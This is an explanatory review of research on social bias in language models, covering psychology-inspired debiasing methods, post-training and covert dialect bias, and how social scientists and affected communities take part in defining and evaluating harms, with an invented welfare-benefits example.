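The stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002, holds that people judge a group mainly on warmth (whether its members mean well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021) explains that people tend to harm and neglect groups they see as cold and incompetent. In peaceful times, people may tolerate groups they see as cold but competent, but they may attack those groups during unrest.

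Many stereotypes combine positive and negative traits, and models reproduce this. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) reports how six current models rated people from 34 regions. The models tended to rate people from "warmer" regions as less competent, with correlations from −0.56 to −0.16. The pattern was statistically clear in every model except GPT-5.4.

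Most earlier methods for removing bias need word pairs for each group, such as "man" and "woman" for gender. Two general axes might also cover groups that have no such list. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) tested this on word embeddings. The method used pairs such as "able" and "unable" to find the direction in which their embeddings differ, then reduced that component in the embeddings of other words.

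The researchers measured bias by ranking professions by how close they were to male words, ranking them again by closeness to female words, and correlating the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means gender makes no difference to the order. They did the same for race and age. The table shows the results for their most effective way of removing a direction.

| Word pairs used for the repair | Gender | Race | Age |
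|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Pairs for the group in question | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Warmth and competence pairs | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The general axes did almost as well as the specific lists, but the method of removing the direction mattered more than the choice of words. With a simpler method, the gender and race scores hardly improved, whichever word pairs the team used. Using the general axes also lowered accuracy on a standard set of analogies from 0.39 to 0.29, though using the lists for gender, race and age together lowered it further, to 0.25. On a second bias test, the gender score became slightly worse. In a later paper, *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model* (2023), Omrani, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues report that the approach also roughly matches group-specific methods in language models.

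Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to make its internal representations of people's names equally close to warm and cold words, and to competent and incompetent words. Before fine-tuning, white Americans' names were closer to warmth than Black Americans' names, with an effect size of 0.77. Afterwards the effect size was −0.12, not reliably different from zero. For competence, it went from 0.67 to −0.18. The tests used different names from the fine-tuning, so the model had not simply memorized the training names. Stereotypes specific to Mexican American women also weakened, from 0.50 to 0.08, although the training had not targeted them.

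These numbers measure a model's internal representations, and Ungless and colleagues cite research showing that such measures often fail to predict bias in use. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) provides an example, using a dataset of 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers trained a legal version of BERT to predict which rights each applicant accused a government of violating, and added a penalty for stereotyped representations of warmth and competence. The penalty did not reduce the differences in predictions between demographic groups. A conventional method that used gendered word pairs did not help either, so the failure was not specific to the psychological theory.

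### Five ways to break a habit

Patricia Devine and colleagues treat prejudice as a habit that people can break with practice. In a 2012 study, they taught people five strategies and found a lasting reduction in implicit racial bias. The strategies were to replace a stereotype with a fairer interpretation, imagine someone who contradicts it, look for facts about the individual, take that person's perspective, and seek positive contact with members of the stereotyped group.

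*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with the contact experiment, turned each strategy into three steps. For example, given the claim that women are too emotional to lead, a model first identifies the stereotype. It then gives a counterexample, such as former New Zealand prime minister Jacinda Ardern, and finally adds details about her leadership in a crisis.

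The team compared three ways of teaching the steps: putting instructions or a worked example in the prompt, fine-tuning a model on 500 worked examples and 100 general ones, and having the model revise its first answer by following the steps. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-27B on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ and two tests of whether a model links pronouns with stereotypical jobs.

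Revision alone and revision with fine-tuning had the two best average ranks on all three models, ahead of eleven other methods. In the best case, average bias was 2 percent, with 90 percent accuracy on reasoning tests. Fine-tuning alone gave only a modest improvement. When one model learned the steps from examples about gender, its bias about other characteristics also fell, by up to 14.8 percentage points.

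The scoring makes these results hard to interpret. On StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the bias score is how far the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence is from 50 percent, so a model that chooses at random gets a perfect score of 0. The untrained model in the checkpoint study by Yahia and colleagues favored the stereotyped sentence in 46 percent of pairs, so its bias score would be only 4. High accuracy on the reasoning tests shows that the repaired models were not answering everything at random. But Raj and colleagues acknowledge that the models may just have become better at producing the kind of output that scores well on benchmarks.

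Positive contact also translates only loosely from people to models, because people meet someone, while the model has to "recall" a meeting that never happened and so generates a fictional one. Raj and colleagues say they do not claim that a model experiences contact or empathy.

### What human feedback leaves in place

Ordinary post-training can improve a model's answers without changing the associations behind them. Suppose raters prefer a helpful reply to a rude one when the question is written in African American English (AAE). Training on that preference makes helpful replies more likely. But if neither reply shows whether the model associates the dialect with low-status jobs, the training is unlikely to weaken that association.

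Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B in *Aligning to What?*. They trained the base model with three common methods for learning from preferences, using a public set of human judgments about which replies are more helpful and less harmful. They then ran the matched-guise test of Hofmann and colleagues, comparing AAE with Standardized American English (SAE).

None of the methods changed the overall pattern of covert bias much, but they changed the responses to named racial groups more. Before and after training, the model linked both very favorable and very unfavorable adjectives with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE. In tests where the AAE and SAE texts differed in meaning, almost every model linked AAE with less prestigious jobs. Longer training and other sets of preferences made little difference.

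The team also had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate nearly 75,000 of the preference examples into AAE. Training on the translations shifted the scores toward AAE, but the general pattern remained. Machine-written dialect can be a caricature, so this was a weak test of whether authentic AAE would help.

Training on example answers before training on preferences made the associations harder to change. Without that first step, one preference method raised the average adjective score by 0.175, so a typical adjective became about 19 percent more likely after AAE relative to SAE. With the first step, the increase was about 5 percent. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that the first step hardens biases, but it may simply have left preference training with less to change in general.

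Meta's own post-trained version, Llama 3 Instruct, came closest to treating favorable and unfavorable adjectives alike, but it linked nearly all of them with SAE. Barnhart and colleagues call this a new bias. But if favorable and unfavorable adjectives both become less likely after AAE text, the model may just be assigning more probability to other words.

The experiments used small models and a fine-tuning method that adjusts relatively few parameters, and the preference data contained little about dialect. The results are therefore good evidence that general feedback does not remove this bias, but weaker evidence that feedback designed to remove it would fail.

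Trying to remove a bias from a model can strengthen the bias. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Mendelson and Belinkov, which found that training a model against a bias can make that bias easier to detect in the model's internal representations.

### When "black" means only a color

Sun, Mao and colleagues, including Hofmann and Bai, found in *Aligned but Blind* (2025) that post-training can also make covert bias worse. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. They asked the model directly how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". They also gave it word lists in which it had to pair "black" and "white" with words for weapons, guilt and unpleasant things, or with their opposites.

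Post-training reduced biased answers to the direct questions from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. On the word lists, however, it raised the share of biased pairings from 64.1 to 91.4 percent, where chance would give 50 percent. The post-trained model's share was almost the same, 93.6 percent, when the prompt stated that the words were colors, but it fell to 38.5 percent when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two words.

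Sun and colleagues suspected that the post-trained model represented "black" as a color and therefore didn't apply what it had learned about avoiding racism. To check, they copied the activations for "black" and "white" from a word-list prompt into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or color. The post-trained version of the smaller Llama 3 8B then gave "color" a probability 0.188 higher than "race", nearly the same gap as when the prompt had mentioned color (0.189). The base model gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities. With activations for names, the post-trained model strongly favored "race", so it could still represent race when the context made it clear.

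The study compares this with race-blindness in people, who often avoid mentioning race in classrooms and job interviews so as not to seem prejudiced. Psychologists have found that this can let subtle bias persist. The resemblance is limited, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. People who avoid the subject usually know the other person's race and may have strategic reasons for staying silent, whereas the model seems to settle on one meaning of an ambiguous word.

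It also affects what the 91.4 percent means. A model that pairs the color black with unpleasant words may be repeating an old metaphor rather than judging Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for representational harm, but an association that meets it does not show that the model would treat a Black applicant worse.

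Their repair strengthens the model's representation of race. In the first version, they took activations for "black" and "white" from a prompt about race and inserted them while Llama 3 8B completed the word lists. This reduced biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Inserting the activations worked best in early layers and had little effect in late ones, so the meaning of the words seems to be set in the early layers.

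In the second version, they fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race. Biased pairings fell to 42.3 percent when they changed only the early layers and to 58.7 percent when they changed only the late layers. The table shows the results on other tests.

| Layers changed | Biased answers to direct questions (%) | Biased answers on BBQ (%) | Replies with no clear answer (%) |
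|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 46.5 | 0.7 |
| Early | 11.5 | 26.4 | 3.7 |
| Late | 15.1 | 40.7 | 17.4 |
| All | 0.5 | 31.1 | 16.8 |

The early-layer repair is the most convincing because the model still answered nearly every question. When one reply in six gives no clear answer, some of the apparent improvement may come from evasion.

However, the fine-tuning may have taught the model to talk about discrimination as well as to recognize race. One training answer states that Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias. The experiment with activations adds no such statements, so it better isolates the recognition of race, and it had a smaller effect.

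Making a group explicit does not always help. In the attitude tests, naming a dialect often produced more bias than quoting it. A tweet in AAE also has no single ambiguous word for a developer to clarify, so this remedy may not work for dialect.

### Whether the psychology does any work

A remedy can succeed for reasons unrelated to the theory that inspired it. El Kacemi and colleagues checked for this by repeating their training with shuffled word pairs, which should remove the contrasts that define warmth and competence. The original penalty had made the model's explanations less faithful, meaning that the words marked as important were worse at reproducing the prediction on their own. The shuffled pairs had the same effect, which shows that the theory did not cause it. Because neither version reduced disparities, the check cannot show whether the theory would matter in a remedy that worked.

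The five strategies in *Debias It Yourself* had nearly the same effect, which the researchers attribute to the psychological framing that all five share. Another possibility is that any second look at an answer helps. In the word-list tests by Apsel and Jones, reasoning greatly reduced the bias of Claude Opus 4.1 without any psychological strategy.

However, telling Llama 3.3 70B to think step by step made no difference in their test, whereas guided revision reduced that model's bias on the five benchmarks. Because the tests differ, this is only weak evidence that the content of the instructions matters. One of the eleven rival methods also used prompts to reduce stereotyping, but without the five strategies. It did worse than the best version of guided revision on the two smaller models, but the gap was narrower on Llama 3.3 70B.

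A placebo would be more informative. Researchers could have a model revise each answer for clarity or grammar in three steps of the same length, and compare the results with those of the five strategies. Comparing the strategies with a plain request to avoid stereotypes would show whether they add anything to stating the goal.

To test the contact hypothesis, researchers could fine-tune copies of a model on the same questions and answers but different stories. One set of stories would meet Allport's conditions, another would describe rivals of unequal status, and a third would describe the weather. Allport's theory predicts that the first set will work best. If all three worked equally well, any improvement would come from the answers rather than the stories. A fourth copy, trained on the same number of varied examples that mention no social groups, would show how much the scores change with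 further training of any kind.

The matching control for the repair by Sun and colleagues would insert activations for an unrelated concept into the same early layers. If this reduced biased pairings just as much, disturbing those layers, rather than awareness of race, would explain the drop.

Psychology has so far been more useful as a source of ideas than as an explanation of why a repair works. Researchers used the stereotype content model to cover many groups with two axes, and race-blindness gave them an idea of where to look inside Llama 3, but neither use requires a language model to have a human mind.

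### Narrow gains and over-correction

A remedy also has to work outside the tests its makers chose. Gupta and colleagues reviewed 273 papers on bias in language models and found that remedies often targeted one kind of bias and might not generalize. Nearly half the papers were about gender. The contact experiment fits this pattern, since the model scored near-perfectly on the experiment's own prompts but improved only slightly on BBQ. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reduce dialect bias, and the improvement in separate ratings did not reliably carry over to side-by-side ones.

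*Debias It Yourself* did better, because none of its benchmarks supplied training examples. But all five benchmarks test for stereotyping, and a model that has learned to recognize a stereotype may do well on them and still rank job applicants unfairly. Matched applications, or texts in AAE, would be a more demanding test.

The opposite risk is that a remedy over-corrects. The contact experiment counts every refusal of a friendly action as bias, including refusals to cooperate with people because of their political ideology, though some of those refusals are based on what the person actually believes rather than on a stereotype.

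The training data for *Debias It Yourself* has a similar problem. The researchers combined every group in a category with every stereotype for that category, so the age data pairs toddlers with the stereotype of being too young to vote wisely. The stereotypes for disability include the claim that a condition makes everyday tasks difficult, which many disabled people would call a fact. A model trained to dispute that claim could be less helpful to someone who asks how to manage a kitchen with one hand.

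An average score can hide this kind of error. If a model favors the stereotyped sentence for half the groups and the opposite sentence for the other half, it averages 50 percent on CrowS-Pairs, which is the ideal score. In the word lists with names, the post-trained Llama 3 70B gave biased pairings 38.5 percent of the time, below the neutral 50 percent. It may have favored Black names, as most recent models did in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. Or it may have declined to answer some prompts, which would lower the score because only biased pairings count toward it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by separately reporting the pairings against each group and the non-answers. They could also add questions where a difference between groups is real and relevant, such as who is old enough to vote.

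## Case studies of social scientists taking part in evaluation

Before developers can repair a model, someone has to decide which harm to reduce. Computer scientists have often made that decision without stating it, and social scientists have argued for years that they should help make it.

### Two reviews of research on bias

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) searched the main archive of language technology papers for the words "bias" and "fairness", then followed citations to find papers the search had missed. For each of 146 papers, they compared the harm that motivated the work with the harm its method measured or reduced. A paper could fall into several categories.

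| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a method for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable links between output and a group's typical language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The largest mismatch between the harms that papers raised and what they measured was in allocational harm. Many papers cited the risk that biased word embeddings might distort résumé screening but measured only the embeddings. About a third of all the papers expressed no apparent ethical concern, and these often treated bias as a cause of errors. Few papers drew on research outside their field, although work on stereotyping did borrow from psychology, including the Implicit Association Test.

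Blodgett and colleagues recommended that researchers use existing scholarship on language and social hierarchy, and state which system behaviors are harmful, to whom, and why. They also asked researchers to learn from the people affected, and to question how much power technologists have over them.

In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) screened 727 papers from ten years of work at four leading venues or publishers and analyzed 189 of them. Of these, 155 (82 percent) did not define bias in words; 61 gave only examples, and 94 relied on a formula or score. Other researchers had cited the 2020 review more than 1,400 times, but only three papers in the sample explicitly referred to its advice when defining bias.

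These figures don't show that the field got worse, because the 2020 review assessed whether a paper's motive was clear, while Ghosh and Wilson checked whether it defined "bias". A paper can explain how women lose job offers without defining that word. The later review also gives two different counts of recent papers without a definition, 94 of 155 in its abstract and 74 of 136 in its introduction, so its figures are weak evidence about the trend since 2020.

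Its evidence on coverage is stronger. Of the 189 papers, 151 studied gender, and 138 of those treated gender as binary. Only 57 studied race or ethnicity. Some researchers said they chose gender because labeled data were easy to find. Most papers (163) introduced a new method or benchmark, but only 20 described how to apply the findings to a real system.

### A proposed division of labor

Davies and colleagues divide the work of making models socially responsible into three parts: understanding how a model might reinforce or change systems of power (the institutions and customs that distribute money, status and authority), designing technical changes, and anticipating what will happen when people use the model in a particular setting. They consider AI researchers best suited to the second part and social scientists to the other two. AI researchers still have a role in all three, because someone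 has to express each goal in terms that a computer can measure.

One example is an app that retouches selfies. A social psychologist could warn that a filter that slims bodies or lightens skin may harm users' body image or reinforce a racial hierarchy. Engineers could then change the filter, and the psychologist could study whether the change helps.

They also divide responsibility between providers, which make foundation models, and deployers, which build products with them. Providers should tell deployers what biases a model has learned. Deployers know how people will use the product, so they are best placed to consult experts on that use. If providers leave all the work to deployers, the most careful deployers pay the most and may lose business to careless competitors.

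In practice, the roles of engineers and social scientists overlap. An engineer who chooses a metric is also deciding which harm counts, and evaluators can do little with a harm that a sociologist has identified but no one can observe. The two groups therefore have to define harms together as well as exchange results.

### A definition of erasure and 23 people who tested it

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) drew on a theory from linguistics about what people do with words, such as promising, refusing or excluding. They used it to define erasure as speech that disempowers a group by treating people as more alike than they are, and so strengthens a harmful social hierarchy. They listed 12 patterns of erasure, including denying that a group exists, confusing one group with another and playing down a group's suffering.

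In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (2026), Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues held six workshops in New York to test this definition with 23 people. Participants first described their own experiences, proposed definitions and wrote examples. They then sorted sentences into erasure, other harm and no harm. The researchers showed them the definition and the 12 patterns only after these exercises, because seeing them earlier might have narrowed participants' answers. The workshops ended with longer stories about chatbots.

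Participants largely agreed with the definition but found it unclear in places. They saw a notice for a women-only event as exclusion, not erasure. When a similar notice told trans women to stop "invading" women's spaces, they called it erasure, because it denied that trans women are women. The list of patterns includes excluding people but doesn't clearly separate these two cases.

They also found harms that the definition missed. One participant described companies selling the Chinese game mahjong as their own creation, and Nguyen and colleagues propose adding a pattern for failing to credit a group's cultural contributions. Another said a chatbot commits erasure if it keeps assuming couples in love stories are heterosexual, even after a hundred prompts. Even an accurate classifier would miss this if it judged one story at a time.

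Nguyen and colleagues were more cautious about a complaint that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" erase people by dismissing their views. They noted that these labels refer to political positions rather than marginalized groups, and left the question open. They write that they used participation to improve the definition but did not give participants full authority over it.

The sample also limits the result. Participants leaned liberal, about half used AI in their jobs, and only three identified as Black. People who saw the finished definition tended to say it looked reasonable, so the researchers advise asking directly what is missing.

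Other projects involve people earlier. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with community members on the criteria for judging images of artifacts from their own culture. An AI model can then apply the criteria so that people don't have to score every image, but someone still has to check that the model applies them as the community meant.

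*Reality Check* (2025) distinguishes consultation from co-creation, in which the people affected take an active part in design and deployment. It also describes guidance from the UK's Alan Turing Institute that begins by identifying the groups a system is most likely to harm. A developer who recruits whoever answers an advertisement may miss those groups.

### Letting a language model draft the definition

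Literature reviews and workshops take time, so *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could draft definitions. In the simple version, o3 received one prompt with instructions and quality criteria. In the longer version, several copies of o3 reviewed the literature, simulated a panel of experts, and wrote and criticized drafts.

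The team tried both versions on hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy (how much a chatbot seems to understand and care about its user). For comparison, they converted a published account of each concept into the same format. One expert per concept then spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Hate: one prompt | Hate: panel | Hate: published | Empathy: one prompt | Empathy: panel | Empathy: published |
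|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Usable for measurement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fine distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Traceable reasoning and sources | – | 3 | 4 | – | 2 | 5 |

The AI drafts often scored higher than the published accounts, but this doesn't show that o3 defines concepts better than researchers do. The published papers were not written to fit the format, and each score is one person's judgment. Both experts also co-authored the study, although they did not help produce the drafts.

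The main fault in the AI drafts was inconsistency. One draft placed non-binary people under both "gender" and "gender identity", so two annotators could label the same insult differently. Another identified emotional support by searching for words such as "listen" and "understand", which would miss support expressed differently and count unsupportive sentences that contain those words.

The team also measured how well the labels from one definition predicted the labels from another:

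recoverability = 1 − (uncertainty that remains / uncertainty at the start)

A score of 1 means the first definition captures every distinction in the second, and 0 means it doesn't help predict them. For empathy, the two AI drafts scored 0.28 and 0.32 against each other, while all comparisons with the published account scored between 0.12 and 0.17. The low scores don't show which definition is best. But the same model wrote both drafts, so a developer who compares them may find agreement where an outside expert would object.

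Agarwal and colleagues say simulated experts cannot replace real experts or affected communities. The simulated experts' draft definitions are more useful as something for people to criticize, particularly for teams that would otherwise write no definition.

### Inside a company and a public agency

As a doctoral student in the history and philosophy of science, Johnson spent a year as an intern in Google Research's AI ethics department. The internship's main product was a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of people in many countries. Johnson ran it on PaLM, a Google model from 2022 that preceded Gemini, but published the work only in a 2026 thesis. The method can still be useful, but the results came too late to help anyone decide whether to use PaLM.

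The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, runs a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* lists linguistics, psychology and humanistic social science among the team's fields, along with computer science.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil et al., 2025) reports on a pilot with seven applications from five organizations. The applications had to plan meals, plan trips or discuss television series without spoilers. The team tested them with scripted prompts, with people trying to make them fail, and with people using them normally. Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations, and the human testers answered questionnaires.

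Results depended heavily on the kind of test, and also on who judged the risk. In NIST (2025), which reports risk scores out of 10, one meal planner scored 6.30 on scripted prompts, 3.39 when people tried to make it fail and 2.80 in normal use. In normal use, annotators gave the planner 3.56 and users gave it 2.03. For an application that discussed television, users saw more risk (5.00) than annotators did (3.58).

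But the pilot provides little evidence on social bias. NIST describes the meal task as a stand-in for risks of personalization, "such as harmful bias". A meal planner that remembers a nut allergy could still give worse advice to someone who writes in African American English (AAE).

The program continues, and NIST's list of publications includes a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, dated September 18, 2026. In August, the agency also published a draft of a broader method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took public comments until October 6. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA is not a certification program, so companies that take part get information but no official approval.

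### An invented example: advice about benefits

Suppose a city buys access to a foundation model to build an assistant that tells residents which welfare benefits they can claim. City officials worry that the assistant will give worse advice to people who write in African American English (AAE) than to people who write in Standardized American English (SAE).

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) checks the involvement of stakeholders against a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. A simpler version for this project might look like this:

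| Stage | Who decides | Who advises | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm | City official and claimants' panel, jointly | Sociologist, caseworkers | Missed benefits matter most |
| Define it | Welfare lawyer and sociolinguist | Claimants, engineers | The assistant omits a benefit that the person's facts support |
| Write the questions | Sociolinguist | AAE speakers, caseworkers | 400 pairs with the same facts in AAE and SAE |
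| Run the test | Engineers and statistician | Sociolinguist | Compare the answers within each pair |
| Set the limit, before testing | City official and claimants' panel, jointly | Statistician, lawyer | No release if the gap exceeds 2 percentage points |
| Repair and retest | Engineers, within that limit | Sociolinguist, claimants | Change the system and use new questions |
| Check after release | City official | Sociologist, claimants' panel | Follow claims and interview claimants |

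In African American English, the habitual "be" in "my husband be working nights" marks regular work, while "my husband working tonight" describes one occasion. An engineer without the sociolinguist's knowledge might treat both as informal versions of "my husband is working" and write pairs of prompts that state different facts about the household's income. The assistant could then have good reason to give different advice, and the test would wrongly count the difference as bias.

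Suppose the assistant names the correct benefit for both versions in 340 pairs and for neither in 20. It succeeds only in SAE in 30 pairs and only in AAE in 10. It therefore answers 370 SAE questions correctly (92.5 percent) and 350 AAE questions (87.5 percent), a gap of 5 points. McNemar's test, which the hiring audits also used, gives (|30 − 10| − 1)² / 40 = 9.0, well above the 3.84 needed to make chance an unlikely explanation.

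The assistant's overall accuracy is 90 percent, so a city that required only 90 percent accuracy would release it, but a city that applies the limit in the table can't. If residents asked 20,000 similar questions in AAE each year, the assistant would leave out a benefit in about 1,000 more answers than if they had asked in SAE.

The engineers might have the assistant restate a person's circumstances and ask for confirmation before it gives advice. The retest should include both dialects, since extra questions could also make some people give up. After release, the sociologist could check whether claimants receive the money, which no test of the assistant's answers can show.

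The claimants' panel has real power only because the city can't change the harm or the limit without its agreement. If the panel only advised, an official under pressure to launch could accept the 5-point gap and still truthfully say the city had consulted claimants.

### Time, money and access

Davies and colleagues point out that leading AI research appears at conferences and leading social science in journals, so a joint paper may do little for a researcher's career in either field. They also cite a 2016 study in which interdisciplinary proposals won grants less often. They suggest that conferences should let researchers present a paper and later publish it in a journal, and that universities should give credit for joint work when they decide on promotions.

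Companies that employ social scientists may also decline to act on their findings when doing so would reduce income. Internal studies at Facebook and Instagram found that simple changes to recommendations could lessen harm to teenagers' mental health. According to Davies and colleagues, the companies closed the teams responsible and never adopted the changes widely, because the changes also reduced advertising revenue.

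Davies and colleagues argue that social responsibility can benefit companies, citing research that links it to better financial performance and lighter penalties from prosecutors. But successful companies may simply have more money to spend on social programs, and these studies don't concern AI evaluations. The social media case is more direct evidence of what happens when safety and revenue conflict.

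Even a well-funded team can lack the information it needs. In the benefits example, the city could measure the gap between dialects, but it could not find out whether a pretraining filter had removed AAE, because many developers don't describe their filters. The city could change its own product or choose another model, but only the provider could trace the harm to the training text.

Practical limits shape definitions too. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists choose what their models should predict, describes measurement as making do with what is available. In discussing generative AI, it adds that teams also want measures they can extend and act on. A team may therefore choose a weaker measure because the data for it already exist, much as bias researchers chose gender.

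### Disagreement among the experts

Scholars who take part in evaluation may still define the same harm differently. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) finds that some existing definitions of erasure are too broad to measure and others fit only one setting, such as labeling images. It proposes six components that any definition should specify. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) uses "omission" as the broader term and treats erasure as one form of it. A system can omit a group by not showing it at all, or erase it by depicting it with the symbols of another, usually dominant, culture.

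Suppose an image generator never shows Sámi weddings when users ask for weddings in Norway, and shows a white dress and veil when they ask for a Sámi wedding. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* quotes a broad definition of erasure as a lack of adequate representation, which covers both failures. The narrower definition covers only the second, so two competent teams could report different amounts of erasure from the same images.

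Scholars also disagree about what an evaluation is for. Johnson wants evaluations to describe the values a model expresses without declaring which ones it ought to have. Blodgett and colleagues hold that calling something biased is always a moral judgment, so researchers should state their reasons. An evaluator can do both by reporting how a model answers and arguing separately that some answers are harmful. But a developer deciding whether to release the model must also judge whether its answers are harmful.

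### How developers respond

Model providers already filter web text and repeat the parts they consider valuable. People overlook these choices when they defend providers, as they often do, by saying that web text reflects the world as it is and that providers aren't responsible for correcting it. Davies and colleagues reply that providers then pass the problem to deployers and users, who are less able to solve it.

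Researchers employed by developers often accept the criticism of current tests but worry about scale. Staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and Anthropic helped write *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which calls current evaluation insufficient because common benchmarks have validity problems and case-by-case studies rarely scale. The paper is not a formal reply from their employers and doesn't commit any company to changing its tests.

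Nguyen and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, propose a compromise in which people take part intensively while a team defines a concept, and software then applies the resulting instrument to each new model. This is a reasonable way to limit the cost if the definition stays useful. But language and politics change, and the workshop participants' objections often depended on who was speaking and where, so a developer would have to consult people again from time to time.

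### Whether involvement improves an evaluation

The most direct evidence comes from experiments on single steps, such as labeling data. Blodgett and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which people labeled whether tweets were offensive. Annotators who had been alerted to possible differences in dialect were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African American English (AAE) as offensive. A small amount of linguistic knowledge changed the labels, which would change what a classifier trained on them learned.

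Experts can also find errors that an automated test misses, as Deas and colleagues learned when native speakers checked texts that a dialect classifier had flagged as AAE. The New York workshops similarly revealed missing patterns before anyone built a classifier.

None of this proves that the finished evaluation is better. Nguyen and colleagues did not build an instrument from their revised definition, and they left for later research the question of whether participation makes measurements more valid. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether their drafts improve annotation. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research co-authored the 2020 review, the four-level framework of measurement, the definition of erasure, the workshop study and the study of AI drafts.

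A stronger test would give the same task to many teams and randomly assign half of them to work with social scientists and affected people. Researchers could then compare how well each team's instrument detects harms that users later report. Those reports would be incomplete, because many people who miss a benefit never learn they were entitled to it. Independent caseworkers would therefore also have to review a sample of conversations, including ones that nobody complained about.
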